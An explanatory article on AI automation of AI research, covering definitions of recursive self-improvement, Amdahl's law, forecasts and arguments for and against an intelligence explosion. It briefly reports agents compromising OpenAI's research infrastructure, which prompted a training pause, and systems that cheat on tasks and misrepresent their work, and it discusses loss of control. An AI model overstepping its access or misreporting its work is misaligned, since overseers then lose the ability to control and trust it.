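# Limits on AI systems helping to design their successors

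## What it means for AI to help design its successor

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of it. Now the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic and OpenAI, give a growing part of it to the systems themselves, which write code, run experiments and grade results to help develop the next model. AI R&D automation is the share of this work that AI systems do.

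Experts disagree about how far that share can rise and what would follow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted in July 2025. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very high automation or a slower climb that levels off much earlier. The report concluded that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works.

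### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of what anyone can currently build. It is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers. Its developers start with ideas, write code, prepare data and run small experiments. They then carry out one very large training run, train the model further, test it and release it. This order is approximate. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, 2026), a first attempt at a full list of research tasks, does not sort the tasks by training stage, partly because work such as writing experiment code occurs at several stages.

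The work begins with choosing what to try, such as a new network design or a new way of training. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor, can propose these experiments. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents running on its model Claude carried out an open-ended safety project from start to finish in April 2026, forming hypotheses, testing them and sharing findings with one another. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that people at the company set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

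The next step is to turn the idea into software, which is probably where AI systems do most. Anthropic's engineers can give Claude a goal and a loose description of the problem, and Claude finds the method. The engineers review the result, alongside an automated reviewer that checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, rests on the assumption that much AI research reduces to software engineering. If that is right, skill at coding carries over to much of AI research.

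Preparing a model's training data takes as much care as writing its code. AI models now filter training text at massive scale and grade answers that people once had to grade. They also build practice material, such as reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score). An employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of these environments, far more than he could have made himself. People still decide what the material should teach.

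Because a full training run is expensive, researchers try ideas on small models first. The computing power for these trials is called experimental compute. Anthropic judges that Claude can already match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. When an experiment takes almost no human time, the hard part is deciding which ones are worth the compute and which results to believe.

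The ideas that survive go into the large training run, in which the model learns to predict its data using a huge amount of compute. Much of the work is watching for faults and fixing them, and AI agents are good at this. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate the ongoing incident, with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would have taken a person two to three days. The company's staff still decide whether to start such a run and how large to make it.

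Later training turns the resulting predictor into a model that follows instructions and completes tasks. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Other models often supply the tasks and the scores. People choose the scoring standard and can halt the process. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff paused this kind of training on their latest models for two weeks after they discovered that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure.

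Every part of this work involves evaluation, which limits how much anyone can delegate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement and found the same weak point throughout: a system can improve only as far as some signal reliably distinguishes better from worse. A machine can supply that signal for a mathematical proof or a program with tests, but nobody has a comparable checker for a research direction. AI models write and grade many tests of new models, but people decide which tests count and what result is good enough.

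Release is also a human decision, but a company's researchers often start using a new model before the public can. This internal deployment means a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company has seen it.

### Degrees of automation

"AI does the research" can describe anything from a chatbot that polishes a memo to an agent that works alone. Epoch AI's list sorts more than sixty tasks into six kinds of work (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and rates each task from 0 to 5.

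| Rating | Role of AI | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups or wording; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
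| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

When monitoring a training run at level 3, an engineer asks an agent to plot the errors, reads the plot, and tells the agent which fix to try. At level 4, the engineer asks the agent to keep the run healthy and approves the repairs it proposes. This step is larger than it looks because the agent now chooses the method. It starts a handoff, in which staff transfer research decisions as well as research tasks to AI agents. Anthropic's account of its coding fits level 4, but its account of how well Claude chooses goals puts choosing goals well below that level.

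The ratings are their authors' own estimates, which Epoch AI calls quite subjective. Any list drawn from human work also has a deeper problem, because AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble that work. For example, agents with other ways to communicate may never need to write the summary memo on the list.

Rating each task separately also doesn't show how well a whole field would do without people. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed milestones for measuring this in April 2026, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes them in its survey of the field's vocabulary. AI reaches adequacy when it can just barely produce output with no humans at all. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow a field more than removing all the people would. At supremacy, productivity would rise if the people left. A company could pass these milestones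 and still keep its researchers, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automatability, when AI can do the research as well as people at equal cost, from actual automation, which regulation or slow adoption may delay.

### Recursive self-improvement and its rival meanings

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design better machines, which could do the same. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

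This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a term writers use for at least three different things. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, found that everyone uses it to mean some feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, but that they agree on nothing more. Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback as RSI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper, deliberately uses the term just as broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade.

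Others reserve the term RSI for strong feedback. In the Interconnects AI essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert lists three requirements for RSI: models keep improving on themselves, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the one before, and friction in the loop doesn't grow. Lambert expects plenty of friction, so he denies that RSI is happening, though he agrees that models are becoming central to their own development. What he describes would count as RSI under the broad usage.

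In Anthropic's essay, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Its co-author Jack Clark used the term more loosely in his newsletter the same month. Cunningham records that Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the labs' productivity. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a lab and still disagree about whether RSI has begun there.

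The safest default is to define recursive self-improvement (RSI) broadly, as feedback from an AI system's abilities to the making of better AI systems. Anyone making a claim about it needs to specify how strong and how autonomous that feedback is. Self-sustaining acceleration is a separate term for AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs are held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues prefer this term because writers have used "RSI" so inconsistently, and they use their models of it to answer Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. A machine that can design a better machine may still find each further improvement harder than the last, or run short of something it needs, and in either case no explosion follows.

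"Intelligence explosion" most often means AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Economists sometimes use the term to mean that capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. The real process would depart from the equation before then.

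### The software route and the hardware route

AI can improve AI through better software or through better chips, and the two loops turn at very different speeds.

On the software route, AI systems look for better algorithms. Success is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a given level of ability requires. The gains have been large even with people doing most of the searching. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a November statement in which Anthropic predicted that Claude would eventually discover such "compute multipliers" entirely by itself.

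*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the loop with a simple equation, L = C × A, where L is the AI labour available for research, C is the compute for running AI researchers (inference compute), and A is how efficiently they use it. Suppose an AI researcher finds a change that doubles A. The same chips now do twice as much research, without new factories or power stations, and the larger workforce can look for the next doubling. A company can copy the new code to all its machines the same day. Some improvements take longer to take effect, because a better training method helps only once somebody has trained a model with it. The paper calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and its central result is that progress cannot run off towards infinity unless this time shrinks towards zero.

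Hardware improvements take longer than software improvements. AI can help design a better chip, but a manufacturer must then produce it in volume, and data centres must install it and find the electricity to run it. If new factories are needed, this takes years. More money, such as revenue from AI products, can buy more chips but does little to speed up construction. Software improvements avoid these delays but still depend on hardware, because testing new algorithms requires compute for experiments.

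### Amdahl's law

Speeding up most of a job does less for the whole than intuition suggests. Engineers know the reason as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the original time goes to work that becomes s times faster, and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a 100-day research project with 90 days of coding and running experiments and 10 days of choosing directions and checking results, p is 0.9. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 9 days, the project takes 19, and the overall speed-up is about 5.3. If they become instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days, so speeding up that work alone can make the project at most ten times faster.

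Any step that still runs at human speed is a bottleneck that limits the pace of the whole process, however fast the other steps become. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review began to slow work down as Claude wrote more code. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it lists compute as another constraint.

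The formula partly supports both sides of the debate. If p is 0.9, research speeds up at most tenfold, which is far from an explosion. If p is 0.99, the maximum is a hundredfold, so going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies the maximum speed by ten, as going from zero to 90% does. Because p is a share of time, a company whose AI writes 90% of its code has not automated 90% of its research unless its researchers did nothing but write code.

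Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed job made up of fixed steps, but a real laboratory can drop a step, automate the review that was holding it up, or use the time it saves to try more ideas instead of finishing one sooner. The law also doesn't establish whether gains compound. A research group can become ten times faster once and stay at that speed, without any self-sustaining acceleration.

### Automation, acceleration and loss of control

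Automation, acceleration and loss of control can each occur without the others. AI systems could do all the research without progress speeding up, if new ideas became harder to find as quickly as the number of researchers grew. Progress could also accelerate with people doing the research, if investors paid for many more chips and scientists.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or would have to sacrifice a great deal to do so. It can happen without either of the other two. People could build a system by hand, at an ordinary pace, and then fail to contain it. Automation adds a separate danger, which Toner and colleagues distinguish from the danger of speed. Staff who do less of the research understand less of it, even when they have plenty of time. Good also treated control as a further condition. In a famous passage, he called the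 ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would have to make, but only if it is "docile enough" to explain how they can stay in charge of it. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the passage at length.

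## The view that automated research will soon speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, makes the fullest recent case that automated research could soon set off an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors, who rarely sign the same text, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks who now warn about the technology's dangers, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concentrates on gains from software, with the stock of chips roughly constant.

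### A workforce that enlarges itself

In this view, as AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce of the company that runs them. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further.

Older technologies also have feedback loops, since better chips run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work the loop covers. While people do most of the research, a better tool speeds up only a small part of it. As AI takes over more tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next.

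Their supplement estimates the size of this workforce from the amount of text AI models can generate. Models write in tokens, chunks of text about the length of a short word, and OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate roughly 10 trillion of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the supplement treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times lower or higher, from 2 million to 200 million, and the main text claims only "at least millions", compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

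The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that a company would use all of its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers. The result is also only a headcount, and 20 million researchers sharing one company's experimental chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them.

The number of automated researchers would also grow. The price of running a model of fixed ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. If better software accounted for the whole fall, the same chips could run a hundred times as many AI researchers after eight months to two years. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, so growth from software alone would take longer, and Chan and colleagues say "months or years". By comparison, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades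 to grow a hundredfold.

Some proponents of this view respond to doubts that extra researchers would matter much by considering the reverse. They argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of their speed.

### Why AI research would come early

Chan and colleagues expect automation to reach AI research before most other work. The research is mainly digital, so an AI system needs no physical equipment to do it, and much of it has clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also understand this work better than any other and have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

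Proponents also extrapolate from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take humans. That length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take an expert several months, as many research projects do.

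The point about clear measures is the weakest of these. A program's speed is easy to measure, but in their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu found no comparable checker for a research direction. Chan and colleagues also concede that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that success on benchmarks does not always raise real productivity. Their argument can hold despite these faults, provided the faults shrink as the systems improve.

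### Four frictions

The paper lists four things that push against the feedback loop, and its answers to them vary a good deal in strength.

The first is diminishing returns. In fields from computer hardware to drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries come first. Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work. The paper uses r, the returns to research effort, to judge whether an automated workforce would grow fast enough to compensate. Any value above 1 means acceleration, and the paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

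With average values from those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. The 17 months begin only once AI has fully automated the research, and the calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

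The second friction is the need for compute and data. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion can't happen. But small experiments may be enough, since researchers can already use very small models to predict some large-scale results, and more research might improve those predictions.

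The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028. Models can instead generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from which ones succeed. AI research suits this method because an agent can change some code and quickly see whether the change helped, whereas in biology finding out may take months and cost a great deal.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate and limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law predicts. The paper replies that the list of such tasks can keep shrinking. It cites a model in which fast enough automation leads to explosive growth despite these bottlenecks, but that model automates hardware research as well as software research, so it only indirectly supports a software-only explosion. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult, and the paper calls on companies to report it.

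The last friction is training time, since a frontier training run can take three months or more, however capable its designers are. A company could reduce this delay by continuing to improve one model after its main training instead of starting again, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. The paper has no direct evidence on how much either would help.

The case for this view relies on numerical evidence about diminishing returns and mostly on plausible workarounds for the other limits. Chan and colleagues describe the result as a "coherent pathway" consistent with the evidence. They judge that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it.

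### Three futures, according to Anthropic

The Anthropic Institute, which wrote Anthropic's essay of June 2026, reached a similar view from inside a company. It sketched three futures.

In one scenario, the steep curves of recent years turn out to be S-curves that flatten, perhaps because more compute and data don't produce the judgement of a great researcher, or because chip factories or electricity grids fail to keep up. In a second, AI does most of the development while people still choose directions and judge results, and the gains compound until a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In a third, AI systems design and build their successors themselves. The pace of progress then depends on compute and the discovery of more efficient methods, and people mostly oversee and verify.

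The institute believes the second future is the likely one and a stall is improbable. Every ability it can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has followed the same upward path: "We have not yet seen that curve bend." But an S-curve looks like an exponential until shortly before it bends, so an unbroken trend makes a stall this month less likely without being much evidence against one next year.

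The essay has a better answer to the objection that people still choose the problems, which is the part that matters. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at that. The institute argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who spend their time on the small fraction of work that sets direction can each steer far more research.

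That argument supports a large speed-up more firmly than a compounding one. If setting directions took 5% of the original working time and stays at human speed, Amdahl's law caps the overall speed-up at twentyfold. For the gains to keep compounding, the human share of the work has to keep shrinking, which largely depends on whether AI systems eventually learn research taste, as they have learned other skills they once lacked.

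### When it might happen

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. By early 2026 the group thought events were moving more slowly than the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. The group barely changed its forecasts in August.

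In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

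Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even the fastest version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then projected forward in several ways.

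| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up that each gain in measured ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
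| The speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on about a year of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. The starting figure is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold once models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

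Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a 1.7-fold speed-up, which may sound too small to justify such dates, implies a much larger change in the research itself. Models improve through bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, but faster research directly speeds up only the algorithms. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, research labour must become about four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that labour must become ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. If acceleration of this kind compounds, Cotra's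 simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), one of Chan's co-authors, found strong support in the assessment for the conclusion that full automation is closer, and moderate support for the conclusion that an explosion would follow it. Research had sped up about twofold without running short of compute, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. But compute could still run short later, and he called an explosion "far from inevitable".

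Other forecasters expect a much slower path. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

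This milestone is much broader than a superhuman AI researcher, which could partly reconcile the two sets of dates. They still conflict, because Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%, and that is in most respects a harder test than the panel's.

Timing explains part of the gap, since the survey closed on 11 May, almost six months before METR's assessment appeared. Progress was also outpacing the panel's short-range forecasts. Its median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but three days before the survey closed, METR credited an Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress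 most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That record is evidence against the panel's late dates, but it can't confirm the early ones because they depend on a feedback loop that those 18 months barely tested.

### What its holders do not claim

None of these writers treats an explosion as certain. Chan and colleagues say that the evidence is preliminary and that r could be below 1, in which case progress would fade after full automation. Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable". Lifland and colleagues warn that their modelling may contain errors, and they couldn't determine why their August model had been so inaccurate.

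People who hold this view don't expect faster AI research to transform everything else at the same speed. Chan and colleagues write that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate other technology, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Anthropic gives the example that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

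Chan and colleagues reject the infinite progress that their equations allow, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

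## The view that outside limits will keep progress gradual

Few writers who expect gradual progress deny that AI companies are automating their own research. In a February 2026 essay for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expected each leading company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI agents making up nearly all of it. The dispute is over how much such a workforce could achieve. Ball has stressed obstacles in the outside world that limit what intelligence can achieve. Other writers think AI systems improve mainly at work a machine can check, or that too much of each gain is lost before it can contribute to the next. These arguments are independent, so each needs a separate answer.

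### Experiments, politics and tacit knowledge

Ball's essay *2023* defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. By that definition, he fully expects people to build machines smarter than themselves, probably within a decade. But he argues that there would still be limits on what such machines could do, because intelligence is not knowledge. Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball, but Ball is confident that he would outscore Aristotle on a biology exam. He also doubts that a child with an IQ of 1,000, brought up by Aristotle, would invent all of modern science in a few decades, because most interesting facts about the universe don't follow from first principles.

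Some facts cannot be known in advance. Ball imagines a dry, mountainous planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. If someone asks a superintelligent AI exactly where the rivers and lakes will be in 50 years, he thinks it can only wait and see, because no calculation would finish before they had formed. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Ball expects it in any complex system, such as a cell or an economy, which is why people study these systems through experiments. Experiments take time and often a lot of money. He has promoted automated laboratories that run thousands of them in parallel, since AI's predictions are of little use until somebody tests them.

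Other knowledge already exists but is hard to get. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't write it down. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwanese law forbids anyone to publish some of the company's knowledge. Some of the rest has never been written down, and no single employee has all of it, so an outsider couldn't get it by reading documents or questioning one engineer. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same point about whole economies, where useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people.

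Even inside the laboratory, somebody has to decide which research direction gets compute as long as it is scarce. Ball describes this decision as a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, and thinks it would be much harder to automate than coding.

Ball wrote *2023* mainly to rebut the idea that a superintelligence could quickly take over the world, and most of his obstacles suit that purpose better than a forecast of AI research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the software loop from two hardware loops, one for designing chips and one for producing them. TSMC's know-how is vital for building chips, but a company looking for better training methods on chips it already owns doesn't need it. The software loop could therefore run quickly for some time while factories and governments kept to their usual speed. Chan and colleagues accept much the same limits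 on the wider economy as Ball but still think a software explosion is possible.

His point about experiments does apply to AI laboratories. A large neural network is also a complex system, and often the only way to find out what a new training method does is to train a model with it. How much this slows research depends on how well the behaviour of small models predicts that of large ones, which is an empirical question. Tacit knowledge looks like a weaker obstacle at AI companies than at TSMC. AI companies have detailed records of how their staff work, and a model may be able to learn from thousands of examples what no researcher could state as a rule.

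### Work that a machine can check

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months away. Salvaggio (2026) replied in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that such forecasts generalise from an unusual kind of task. Many recent gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, and code and mathematics suit this method well.

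Salvaggio accepts that the resulting abilities are real but doubts that we can infer much from them about work that no program can grade. Benchmarks can't provide the missing evidence because most of them also need checkable answers. METR relied partly on benchmarks when it estimated how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

Choosing a research question is the obvious example of work that can't be checked against a known answer. Salvaggio cites a test on questions from unpublished papers, in which agents handled the engineering but didn't abandon approaches that weren't working. He also worries about a lack of variety, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to converge on the same tasks. He compares a closed loop of these copies to the feedback from a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker.

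Nathan Lambert made a related complaint about benchmarks in *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025). He wrote that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals, so a steep rise in scores is weaker evidence of general ability than the same rise on unseen tests. Leading models typically start at 0–5% on a hard new benchmark and soon pass 20%, once developers can prepare data in its format. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) goes further, arguing that even fully automated AI R&D would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. An automated laboratory might raise every score it can compute while its models remain mediocre at abilities nobody has learned to measure.

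Some people who work on self-improving AI see the same gap. For the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who had written his doctoral dissertation on the subject at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI. Yang said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that models are not yet good enough at judging their own results. A system that can't tell whether it has built something good may stop improving after one round.

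But research taste may be one more skill that models acquire. Testing a research direction is slow and expensive, but experiments eventually succeed or fail, and a company that runs thousands of them accumulates a record of which ideas worked. It could train a model on that record. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, works on open-ended algorithms, which look for their own next problem. He told Schlak that solutions exist for every obstacle and only need refining, and he compared self-improving AI with image generation before 2016. Clune has every reason to be optimistic, since he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such a system. Even so, in July 2026 he gave self-improving AI only a 10% chance of arriving within two years, and 50% within five. That is much more cautious than Lifland and colleagues'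 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though the two milestones may not be equally demanding.

Ball gives another answer to Salvaggio. He writes that models rarely come up with great research ideas, then asks, "But do they need to?" He imagines a company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for improvements within current methods and 200 explore new ones. The 800 find small gains from faster code, cleaner data and minor changes to the network, and a program can measure many of these gains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says such gains together make a company's use of compute about four times as efficient each year. Agents with no research taste could do much of this work, and a gifted researcher could use many of them to test ideas that would otherwise wait for months. If Ball is right, the lack of an answer key limits which kinds of progress speed up, but a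 company could still move much faster overall.

### Gains that leak away

In an essay for Interconnects AI, Lambert predicts that friction in the self-improvement loop will make progress look closer to a straight line than an exponential in retrospect. He calls this "lossy self-improvement".

Part of the loss occurs because agents can optimise only narrow targets. They are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert thinks the best researchers are the ones who can make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in later training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He also heard similar promises during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, when enthusiasts expected a field called AutoML to automate model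 design, but AutoML never changed his job.

Adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher who starts using three or four gains a lot. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, because similar models propose similar solutions. He adds that human leaders will keep deciding who gets the expensive compute, though he considers this a minor friction.

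Lambert takes the idea behind these examples from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. Allen called this the complexity brake. As evidence, he cited a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900. This is not very persuasive, because patents are a poor measure of discovery and the computer was invented after the peak.

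In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship was constant, each doubling of token use came with about 7% more experiments. The comparison probably understates the benefit of AI, because counting experiments misses any improvement in their quality, and a chip shortage would hold the count down however useful the AI agents were.

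Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, separates speed from intelligence. Many agents working in parallel can finish a divisible job sooner. On harder problems, the experiments he reviews show gains from extra agents that shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, whereas studies that predict an explosion assume that extra agents keep helping far more. He expects a self-sustaining loop to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could provide them. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay on his blog, mentions that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and that many people credit a large swarm of agents. This success is awkward for Naam's argument, but less so for Salvaggio's, because a machine can check a proof.

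Naam's most direct challenge is to the trend in task length that supports many of the early dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the two companies. Extrapolating METR's measurements to 1 September 2026 gives tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He considers the objections that some real tasks are impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. The gap is still large enough that extending METR's trend to research projects lasting months is risky. It is weaker evidence about the overall speed-up, because agents that need help every few minutes can still save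 a researcher a great deal of time.

How much these losses matter depends on how steeply returns diminish. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, works through one case. Suppose a machine's intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt ∝ log I

After a time T, intelligence I has grown roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. According to the post, it is very plausible that designing machines has steeply diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does. That is enough to refute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the slow growth results from assuming that the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of I. If the rate is proportional to the square root of I, returns still diminish, but intelligence grows with the square of time, so progress keeps getting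 faster. If the rate is proportional to I itself, growth is exponential.

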